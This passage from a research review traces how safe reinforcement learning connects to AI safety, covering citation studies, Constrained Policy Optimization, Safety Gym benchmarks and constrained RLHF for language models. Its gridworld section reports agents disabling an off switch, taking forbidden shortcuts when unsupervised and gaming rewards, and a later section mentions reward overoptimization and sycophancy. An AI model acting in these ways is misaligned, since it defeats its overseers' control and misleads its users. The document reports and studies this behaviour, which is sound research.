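In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a map of science that clusters publications by who cites whom. They chose keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, and the ten for robustness included "safe exploration". In 42 clusters, at least 5 per cent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each of these clusters and kept 13, then read a random sample of abstracts from each of the 13 and kept the eight in which at least 40 per cent looked relevant. These eight contained 15,197 papers.

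None of the eight clusters is about safe reinforcement learning. The largest, with 4,406 papers, deals almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. The other two robustness clusters cover testing, verification and other kinds of attack. The three contain almost no papers from before 2014, so nearly all the older reliability research must be elsewhere on the map. The five clusters that dropped out in the last step were candidates for interpretability, so safe reinforcement learning had already disappeared by then.

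Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers published between 1985 and 2019 by searching three databases, with separate queries for topics such as value alignment, safe exploration and distributional shift. They adjusted each query until about 90 per cent of a sample of its results were relevant. They found that safe exploration was a small but growing topic and that interpretability contributed most to the field's growth.

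In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read fewer papers more closely. Their database search, which ended in November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following the references of 11 influential papers. After screening, 383 remained. They then used a program to map which terms appeared together in the titles and abstracts. The terms fell into four groups: safe reinforcement learning (with terms such as "constraint violation" and "Markov decision process"), supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and the social concerns behind the research. Of the 383 papers, 54 dealt with unsafe exploration and 47 with data whose distribution changes.

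| Study | What it grouped | Basis for grouping | Place of safe reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | papers | citations | no cluster |
| Juric and colleagues | papers | search phrases | small, growing topic |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | terms in 383 papers | appearing together | one of four groups |

The three studies are not fully independent because they all took categories from the AI company DeepMind. Toner and Acharya, like Juric et al., relied on a 2018 post by DeepMind's safety researchers that lists unsafe exploration as a robustness problem. These counts therefore include the older topic under a heading that AI safety researchers had already given it.

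### Search terms

A keyword search finds older work only if that work uses the same words. To find work on safe exploration, Juric and colleagues searched for that phrase together with "AI". Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper has the phrase in its title, but a paper on constrained Markov decision processes or risk-sensitive control may never use it. Neither Juric and colleagues' queries nor Toner and Acharya's keywords included "constrained Markov decision process", "covariate shift" or "concept drift". Toner and Acharya also left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it in so many areas of machine learning.

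The new field's name works even less well as a search term. For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "AI safety" or "safe AI". Only 14 of their 608 documents date from 2016 or earlier. That figure shows when the phrases became common, but it is little evidence of when the research began, because a paper on "safe reinforcement learning" doesn't match unless it also contains one of the two phrases.

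By contrast, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search was too broad. It accepted any term for AI or machine learning, including "reinforcement learning", combined with any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". A control engineer's paper on robust reinforcement learning would match even if the engineer had never heard of alignment. They then screened out papers that did not give safe AI as a motive, but many safe reinforcement learning papers would pass that test too. It is therefore unsurprising that safe reinforcement learning emerged as a theme.

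Broad queries also affected Juric and colleagues' totals. *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most papers on technical AI safety, with 249. Decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929), an older technique for reasoning with vague categories, were among the most frequent keywords. Much of the growth they measured was apparently in applied work on prediction programs that people can interpret, which has little to do with either literature compared here.

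### Cluster boundaries

Whether a topic passes Toner and Acharya's 5 per cent rule depends on how concentrated its papers are. Suppose 80 papers mention safe exploration, and the map places them in a cluster of 2,000 papers on reinforcement learning. If no other keyword appears in that cluster, the share is 4 per cent and the whole cluster drops out. In a cluster of 1,000, the same 80 papers would make up 8 per cent, and the cluster would pass. Toner and Acharya warned that some reward-learning papers might be hidden in clusters on ordinary deep reinforcement learning, and the same could easily be true of safe exploration.

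The requirement that half of a cluster's papers be about AI would also exclude clusters of operations research on constrained MDPs or control engineering on H-infinity methods, no matter how many of their papers dealt with safety.

The same rule excluded the cluster that contains "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but Toner and Acharya described it in an appendix anyway. It has 1,268 papers, of which they judged 41 per cent relevant to AI safety or to the risks and future of AI. Its four most cited works were, in order, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, "Concrete Problems", Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

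"Concrete Problems" appeared on the map among speculative books, although its own references are mostly technical. This is probably because the works citing it greatly outnumber the 170 it cites. If so, its position reflects how later authors used it. By 2021, when Toner and Acharya took their data, its strongest links were apparently to general writing on the future of AI. However, the map gives each paper only one position, so it cannot show weaker links. Hundreds of safe reinforcement learning papers could cite "Concrete Problems" without changing its position.

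Research in the same cluster does not necessarily have the same purpose. The most cited works in the reward-learning clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, so the map does connect recent research to older work there. But Toner and Acharya thought much of the research in those clusters had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

The cluster boundaries also changed when CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021. The eight clusters no longer exist in their original form, though each has a close match. Toner and Acharya give two figures for the relevant share of one reward-learning cluster, 81 per cent in the main text and 56 per cent in the appendix. The difference is well beyond their stated margin of 10 points.

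### Work outside the journals

A large part of the alignment literature never went through peer review. CSET's data include preprints but apparently not blog posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, so preprints could enter their sample mainly through the 117 papers they found by following references, which were about 4 per cent of the candidates. They also left out the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish and discuss ideas. These exclusions make AI safety look more like academic safe reinforcement learning, because they remove the writing that differs most from it.

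Juric and colleagues wrote that the habit of publishing in blogs and their comment sections makes ideas harder to share and "reinventing more likely". They added that some organizations, such as MIRI, had decided to keep most of their work unpublished for security reasons. Blogs could plausibly make reinvention more likely, because a referee who knows constrained MDPs can tell an author that a result is 20 years old, while a blog post may never reach such a reader. But Juric and colleagues gave no example of a reinvented result and did not compare blogs with journals, so their warning is a hypothesis.

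### What counts as AI safety

Later counts vary widely with the definition used. Toner and Acharya's eight clusters made up less than 1 per cent of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, later trained a classifier on a much broader definition, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2 per cent.

In *How we define AI safety*, ETO includes research on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions", such as work on distribution shift. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers both training and deployment, but ETO's emphasis on deployment makes it less clear whether a method that only prevents damage during training would count. ETO also normally excludes research agendas. If applied strictly, that rule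 would leave out "Concrete Problems" and most of the other founding texts.

Different keywords give different results even on the same map. ETO's *Who cares about trust* describes a search by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco, who took terms for trustworthy AI from a US government framework. They found 18 clusters with 29,858 articles from the latest five years. The most prominent topics were privacy, explainability and robustness.

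*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) uses a much narrower definition. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and 2,328 qualified as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. None of its 17 subfields of AI safety is safe reinforcement learning or safe exploration. A paper on constrained MDPs could be classified under reliability or general capabilities, which were treated as separate from safety.

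Whether safe reinforcement learning counts as part of AI safety depends on the definition used, not on whether the two groups of researchers read each other. The broad definitions include it, while the narrow one may exclude it. Counts based on either kind of definition therefore cannot show whether the new field built on the older work.

### A direct count of citations

No published study appears to have measured how often alignment papers cite work on safe reinforcement learning from before 2016. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists citation networks as future work.

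Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, came closest in method, but they studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. They chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, but acknowledged that co-authorship misses influence through reading. That would be a serious gap here, since safe reinforcement learning seems to have influenced "Concrete Problems" mostly through reading.

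A direct count would need a fixed list of older works, drawn up before anyone looks at who cites them. The references in García and Fernández's survey would be a good start, with additions from robust control, dataset shift and the maintenance of deployed systems. The count would also need a list of alignment papers, including preprints and forum posts, chosen without regard to their citations or the word "safe". *TAI safety research*, a dataset of papers labelled by hand according to whether they are about the safety of transformative AI, could supply part of that list. The work would be manageable, because a random sample of 400 alignment papers is enough to estimate a citation rate of about 10 per cent to within 3 points.

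The citation rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for similar papers. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 alignment papers cite the older work, against 80 of 1,000 ordinary reinforcement learning papers from the same years. Alignment researchers then seem to cite it less than half as often. But if only 200 of the alignment papers involve reinforcement learning, and all 30 citations come from those, their rate is 15 per cent, nearly twice that of the ordinary papers. The other 800 may be about interpretability or forecasting, where nobody would expect a reference to Altman's book.

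A count of direct citations can miss influence. An alignment researcher may learn to use a Lagrange multiplier from Constrained Policy Optimization, the deep learning method, and cite only that paper, which in turn cites Altman. Following citations through one intermediate paper would find this influence, but following them through many would eventually connect almost everything. Roytburg and Miller checked their network against chance by shuffling the labels of the two groups 1,000 times. A citation study could do the same, shuffling labels only among papers of the same year and similar subject.

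A citation does not prove that a paper used the work it cites, so someone who knows both literatures would still have to read a sample of the papers. A paper that derives an older method without citing the earlier work may be a rediscovery, but a citation index cannot identify it because the reference is missing. If a paper neither cites nor uses the older methods, the reader has to judge whether those methods would have helped with its problem.

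## Deep reinforcement learning experiments with constraints

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) combined the literatures on safe reinforcement learning and AI safety and tested the result. It cited Altman's book, García and Fernández's survey and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Two of its four authors had worked on safe reinforcement learning before 2016, Aviv Tamar on the CVaR policy gradient and Pieter Abbeel on safe exploration. Joshua Achiam, the first author, was a doctoral student at Berkeley who also worked at OpenAI. Siemens, the company behind the gas turbine experiments of 2008, helped fund the project.

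In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network and there are too many states to list, so the linear program over visits is impractical. The multiplier update scales well, but it can break the cost limit for long periods before it converges. Achiam and colleagues, who worked in this setting, wanted every policy during training to meet the cost limit at least approximately.

### One step of Constrained Policy Optimization

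Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) changes the policy a little at a time. Its theory starts from an exact formula for the difference between a new policy $\pi'$ and the current policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E_{s \sim \pi',\,a \sim \pi'}\bigl[A^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. The same formula holds for costs. The formula averages over the states that the new policy visits, but the learner only has data from the current policy, so CPO uses the current policy's states instead. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error that shrinks as the policies become more alike.

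Each update therefore stays inside a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. Even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations. If $\Delta$ is the change in the network's weights, CPO solves

$$\max_\Delta\ g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + b^\top \Delta \le d, \quad \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta,$$

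where $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of the reward and the cost, and $H$ describes how quickly the divergence grows.

Suppose a policy has two weights, the cost limit is 25 and the current cost is 24. Raising the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the reward and 1 to the cost. Raising the second by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the reward and nothing to the cost. The trust region lets the weights move a distance of at most 0.2. Without the cost limit, the best step would gain 1.0 in reward and bring the cost to 25.6. CPO instead raises the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.17, which gains 0.92 in reward and brings the predicted cost to 25. It then checks this step against its samples and shortens it if necessary.

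If an earlier error has left the cost at 30, no step inside the trust region can bring it down to the limit of 25. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as possible. In the example, the first recovery step lowers the cost to 28 and the second to 26. From there an ordinary step can reach the limit.

Achiam and colleagues proved that, before the straight-line approximations, an update from $\pi_k$ to $\pi_{k+1}$ satisfies

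$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. This bound can be very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140, although a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 after discounting. A stricter version of the update would guarantee the limit itself, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

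CPO also used cost shaping to compensate for approximation errors. A learned model predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and CPO added this probability to the cost.

The experiments used simulated robots that ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. The multiplier method usually met the limit by the end but often broke it earlier. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the multiplier method stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Results with a fixed penalty in the same task were very sensitive to the penalty's size. With a penalty of 1 the robot incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

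### AI Safety Gridworlds

In the same year, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems for AI safety. They placed an agent on a grid of at most ten squares by ten and scored it with a hidden performance function. They called a task a robustness problem if this function equalled the reward, and a specification problem if the two differed, because the reward then left out something the designer wanted.

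They tested two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, the second of which is based on Q-learning. For each problem, the table also gives the year of the oldest work they credit in their opening list.

| Problem | Type | Oldest credit | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruption | specification | 2016 | A2C disabled the off switch; Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | specification | 2016 | both ignored whether they could move a box back |
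| Absent supervisor | specification | 2017 | both took a forbidden shortcut when unsupervised |
| Reward gaming | specification | 2016 | both collected reward without doing the task |
| Self-modification | robustness | none | Rainbow drank whisky that made its later moves mostly random |
| Distributional shift | robustness | 2009 | both did badly when a bridge over lava moved by one square |
| Adversaries | robustness | 2002 | A2C did almost perfectly; Rainbow failed against an opponent |
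| Safe exploration | robustness | 2014 | both reached the goal, but entered the water over 100 times |

AI Safety Gridworlds, by Leike and colleagues, cites the older literature mainly under robustness. They suggested robust control for distributional shift and based their island task for safe exploration on the constraint formulation of Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause. They wrote that earlier researchers had studied safe exploration in detail but had rarely combined their ideas with deep learning. They found no earlier technical work on the absent supervisor problem.

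The whisky task gave the same result as the classroom cliff exercise. Rainbow learned to avoid the whisky once the researchers replaced its Q-learning update with Sarsa's.

The specification failures were expected, since the reward gave the agents no incentive to behave differently. The water result is also weak evidence against the older methods, because Leike and colleagues did not test an algorithm that could use the distance from the water as a constraint. The agents received that distance at every step, but neither of their algorithms could use it that way.

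"AI Safety Gridworlds" argued that specification problems should probably have priority, because an agent that maximizes reward benefits from becoming more robust but has no reason to correct a faulty reward. This is a fair point about the final policy, but during training the agents learned to avoid the water only by falling into it.

### The case for constraints in Safety Gym

OpenAI then built a larger test around constraints. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. Dario Amodei, who had helped found the new field as first author of "Concrete Problems", was now recommending Altman's framework to other researchers.

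Ray and colleagues mainly argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the project, makes the usual case for a limit over a fixed penalty with the example of a self-driving car, whose designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a penalty for collisions. Ray and colleagues added that improving safety usually hardly matters beyond some point, and a constraint can represent that point directly.

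They rejected risk measures on a single return because such measures mix safety with task performance. They also rejected the requirement that every action be reversible, since it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

Ray and colleagues also answered the objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. They replied that researchers could learn costs from human data, as they were doing with rewards. They also conjectured that learned prohibitions would transfer well between tasks, because "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. Their experiments tested neither idea, since the simulator supplied all the costs.

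### Robots among hazards

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Each robot can be set to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Each of these nine combinations comes in versions with no hazards, some hazards or many, which gives 18 environments with constraints and nine without. The hazards include forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so a robot cannot rely on memorizing a safe path.

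An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact or position adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode. To measure safety during training, they used the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The limit corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

The cost rate counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit, but it is an average over all of training, so it can be low even when the early episodes were dangerous. If a robot averages 200 unsafe steps per episode in the first tenth of training and 5 afterwards, its cost rate is 0.0245, which looks acceptable. Ray and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with costs that swing up and down.

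They compared CPO with two standard algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), and with versions of both that used an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The table shows averages over the 18 tasks, relative to PPO without constraints. Excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
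|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The multiplier removed about 97 to 98 per cent of the excess cost, while CPO removed only about 41 per cent, the reverse of the 2017 result. CPO earned much more reward, but Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that broke the limit below every agent that kept it. This rule favours agents that do nothing. On the Doggo tasks, PPO with a multiplier had almost no excess cost but a return of 0.0. CPO's return there was 0.552, but its final excess cost was slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's.

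### Why the stronger theory did worse

Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's poor result to approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. They also left out cost shaping, which had made up for nearly all of those errors in 2017. The poor result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers an update that the program only approximates, and its bound is loose.

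The two methods also probably respond differently to repeated errors. CPO has a Lagrange multiplier too, but computes it from scratch at every update. If each update produces a cost 5 higher than predicted, CPO targets 25 and gets 30 each time. An ordinary multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above 25, so the penalty eventually grows large enough to cancel a constant error. No experiment in the paper isolated this mechanism, and the comparison used only three runs per task with settings tuned by hand.

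Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes Safety Gym as the test that exposed CPO's limits and led to a different approach. Abbeel supervised the thesis together with Shankar Sastry, who had helped develop reachability analysis for hybrid systems in the 1990s. The new approach came from control engineering. It treats the multiplier as a controller with three terms,

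$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\ K_I I_k + K_P e_k + K_D v_k\bigr),$$

where $e_k$ is the present excess over the limit, $I_k$ is the accumulated excess and $v_k$ is the latest rise in cost. Engineers call this proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The ordinary multiplier uses only the accumulated excess, so it reacts late and then stays high for too long. With $K_I = 0.01$, a cost of 45 against a limit of 25 raises the penalty by 0.2 in one round. A proportional term with $K_P = 0.1$ adds 2 immediately and disappears once the cost is back at 25. In Safety Gym, Achiam found that this small change made training much more stable.

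### Larger benchmarks

Later benchmarks made such comparisons easier. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to bring control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers together. The simulator gives a program access to the robot's equations of motion, so both groups can test their methods on the same task. It can also add disturbances. Co-author Angela Schoellig had worked on the quadrotor tests of SafeOpt.

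Safety Gym depended on software that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it as *Safety-Gymnasium*, adding new robots, camera-based tasks and tasks for several agents, and tested 16 algorithms on 54 tasks. On tasks where the robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, PPO with a multiplier reduced the cost by 98 per cent and the reward by 45 per cent. The navigation tasks were harder. The figures below are averages of the published results over 20 of them.

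| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | Average cost (limit = 1) | Average return (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 of 20 | 7.9 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 14 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 9 of 20 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 8 of 20 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 1.3 | 0.67 |

CPO is a form of TRPO, so the last two rows are the fairest comparison, and their results are nearly equal. The large gap found in 2019 therefore does not hold in general. Part of it may have come from the code. On four navigation tasks, CPO's cost averaged 2.8 times the limit with OpenAI's program and 1.5 times with the new one, though CPO also earned less reward with the new one. At the end of training, the PID version broke the limit more often than the ordinary multiplier, but Ji and colleagues found that it spent less of the training far above the limit.

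Many of the same researchers also released *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library with a common framework for running safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Papers from 2025 and 2026 used it for their comparisons, which removed some of the differences between implementations.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly refine the penalty. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gave the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off, so the agent gains little from extra caution, and above the limit the bonus gradually becomes a penalty. The agent stayed within the limit on the speed tasks. On the navigation tasks, Hazra and colleagues chose a setting that put less weight on safety, and the agent often broke the limit while earning more reward. They also found that most of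 the competing algorithms still oscillated around the limit.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds an extra penalty as soon as a policy exceeds the cost limit, much like the proportional term in PID control. The penalty is stronger where changing the network's weights has little effect on the cost and weaker where it has a large effect, which helps to avoid overcorrection. In a comparison of 12 algorithms on nine tasks, the method's final average cost was below the limit of 25 on every task.

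| Task | New method: return / cost | PPO with multiplier: return / cost | CPO: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| Point, button | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 |
| Car, goal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| Car, button | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.9 / 33.3 |

Current methods can therefore keep the average cost near a chosen limit and still do useful work on some tasks. On the task in which a car presses buttons, however, no constrained algorithm in the 2023 comparison earned more than 8 per cent of the return of unconstrained PPO.

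### Violations during training

None of these methods has eliminated violations during training. On three of the speed tasks, Belouadah and colleagues found that their own method took an average of between 2.3 and 7.5 rounds of training to get back below the limit after exceeding it, depending on the task and on how sharply the cost responded to changes in the policy. Their measure of how often violations occur also leaves out the first 30 per cent of training, when an inexperienced robot is likely to do the most damage.

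Even an agent with a perfect safety score in Safety Gym could do a great deal of harm during training. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so exactly 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode would add up to 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo's longer training would allow 2.5 million.

Ray and colleagues suggested that agents should remember past accidents, or learn a model of the environment and plan with it, so that they need fewer accidents before they can recognize danger. *SafeDreamer* (2023) follows the second suggestion and tests a learned world model on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Such a model can reduce the number of real accidents, but it cannot prevent the first ones without outside knowledge.

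### Still in simulation

All the experiments with CPO, the gridworlds, Safety Gym and the two methods from 2025 and 2026 were run in simulators. Ji and colleagues listed transfer to physical robots as future work and warned that their results might not carry over to complex real settings. SafeOpt and the method of Vignola and colleagues have run on real robots, but only with a safe starting controller and strong assumptions. The deep learning methods need much less prior knowledge, but they need millions of steps in which accidents do no harm.

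Ray and colleagues expected developers to start training directly in the real world, mainly because people are hard to simulate. Their examples of systems that would then need safe exploration included robots, power grids, recommender systems and programs that answer medical questions. OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences among the three problems it most wanted to work on next.

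## Language models trained under constraints and risk measures

In 2023 researchers at Peking University combined constraints with human preferences to train language models. OpenAI had hoped to combine the two in robots. Several of the Peking University researchers also built Safety-Gymnasium.

Text generation fits the older framework. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The reward usually comes at the end, when a second model scores the whole answer. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for a constrained MDP because generated text should also stay within limits, such as not inciting harm.

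The main difficulty in training a language model under constraints is measuring harm. In some ways the problem is easier than it is for a robot, because the designer knows the transitions exactly and violations during training matter much less, since a harmful answer in a training run normally injures nobody.

### Separate labels for help and harm

The Peking group's dataset paper, *BeaverTails* (2023), applied PPO with a multiplier to Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) then developed this into a full method.

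In ordinary RLHF, a person picks the better of two answers and has to weigh usefulness against harm to do so. Dai and colleagues began by separating these judgements. They had crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then rank each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent for a single combined ranking.

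The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R(x,y)$, which scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The other labels train a cost model $C(x,y)$. It learns from the harmlessness rankings, and treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary answer of cost 0, so that

$$P(\text{people label } y \text{ harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x,y)}}.$$

A cost of 0 therefore means even odds, and a cost of 5 means a 99.3 per cent chance of a harmful label.

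Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for all possible answers, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi E[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = E[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ demands a lower average cost. A Lagrange multiplier sets the price of cost during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the update as

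$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C.$$

The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $J_C = 5$, one update increases a multiplier of 1 by 65 per cent but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 5 per cent.

### The multiplier against a fixed penalty

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new answers and labels and retraining both scoring models each time. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which on the usual version of that scale means winning about 89 per cent of comparisons.

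The new data and the attacks probably account for part of this improvement. A comparison with fixed penalties isolates the multiplier's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained models on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. Values of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still preferred the model trained with the multiplier.

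CMDP theory suggests the advantage should be smaller, because if the duality gap is zero, the right fixed penalty weight gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem. The right weight may have lain between the seven tested values, or changing the weight during training may have made training easier. The matter isn't settled, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes going back to a fixed penalty.

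### Limits on the reward itself

Constraints can also prevent training from optimizing a reward too far. A reward model only approximates people's judgments, and past a certain point answers get worse as their scores rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect, which is a case of Goodhart's law.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied overoptimization with two rewards at once. Anca Dragan, a co-author, had spoken at the 2016 workshop in Barcelona. The team trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely its wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, the quality of the text first rose and then fell. They called the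 reward value at which quality began to fall a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the original model $\pi_0$ while holding each reward at its proxy point $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[r_i] = \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

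The multipliers weight the rewards, and a weight can become negative if its reward overshoots. This method outperformed PPO with fixed weights, even though PPO had ten tuning runs, the same number needed to find the proxy points. Setting the thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower made the results worse. The constrained method also held up better when training lasted three times as long, because fixed weights suit only the training length they were tuned for.

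The evidence for the method is narrow. Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality by averaging other automatic scores for wording and variety, without human ratings. The method also needs some access to the true objective to locate the proxy points, so it reduces the need for trustworthy judgments but does not remove it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with a learned reward model. A similar limit on the thumbs-up signal might have helped with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy.

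### Training on the worst answers

CVaR needs no separate cost model. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) built on Tamar and colleagues' method. The new program generates a batch of answers, scores them and uses them to update the model. It starts with the whole batch, so that the model also learns from good answers, and gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and a batch of 100, the last stage of training uses the 40 lowest-scoring answers.

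They tested the method on completing film reviews positively and on continuing online text without toxicity. The scores below are averages over the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher is better.

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

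The toxicity results varied little over three runs, but the film results for GPT-2 varied a lot, and those for GPT-J come from a single run. Risk aversion also made the text slightly less fluent. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts good English text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

These tests provide less evidence about rare disasters than the name CVaR suggests. The worst 40 per cent of answers are not rare, and the table covers difficult prompts, not the occasional terrible answer to an ordinary prompt. The update also omits the threshold $\nu_q$ that Tamar and colleagues had shown to be necessary, and uses PPO's estimate of the expected return instead.

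Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, restored a threshold by training a small network to predict it for each prompt. With a separate model for each risk level, their version beat the earlier one in most cases. They then trained a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a medical service could choose more caution than a creative writing tool. On harmful prompts, the worst fifth of this model's answers had an average safety score of 8.54, compared with 8.58 for the best model trained at exactly that level and 5.57 for one trained at $\alpha = 0.9$. The main tests used a model with only 70 million parameters, though Liu and colleagues also tried models of up to 8 billion.

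### Harmful answers under a safe average

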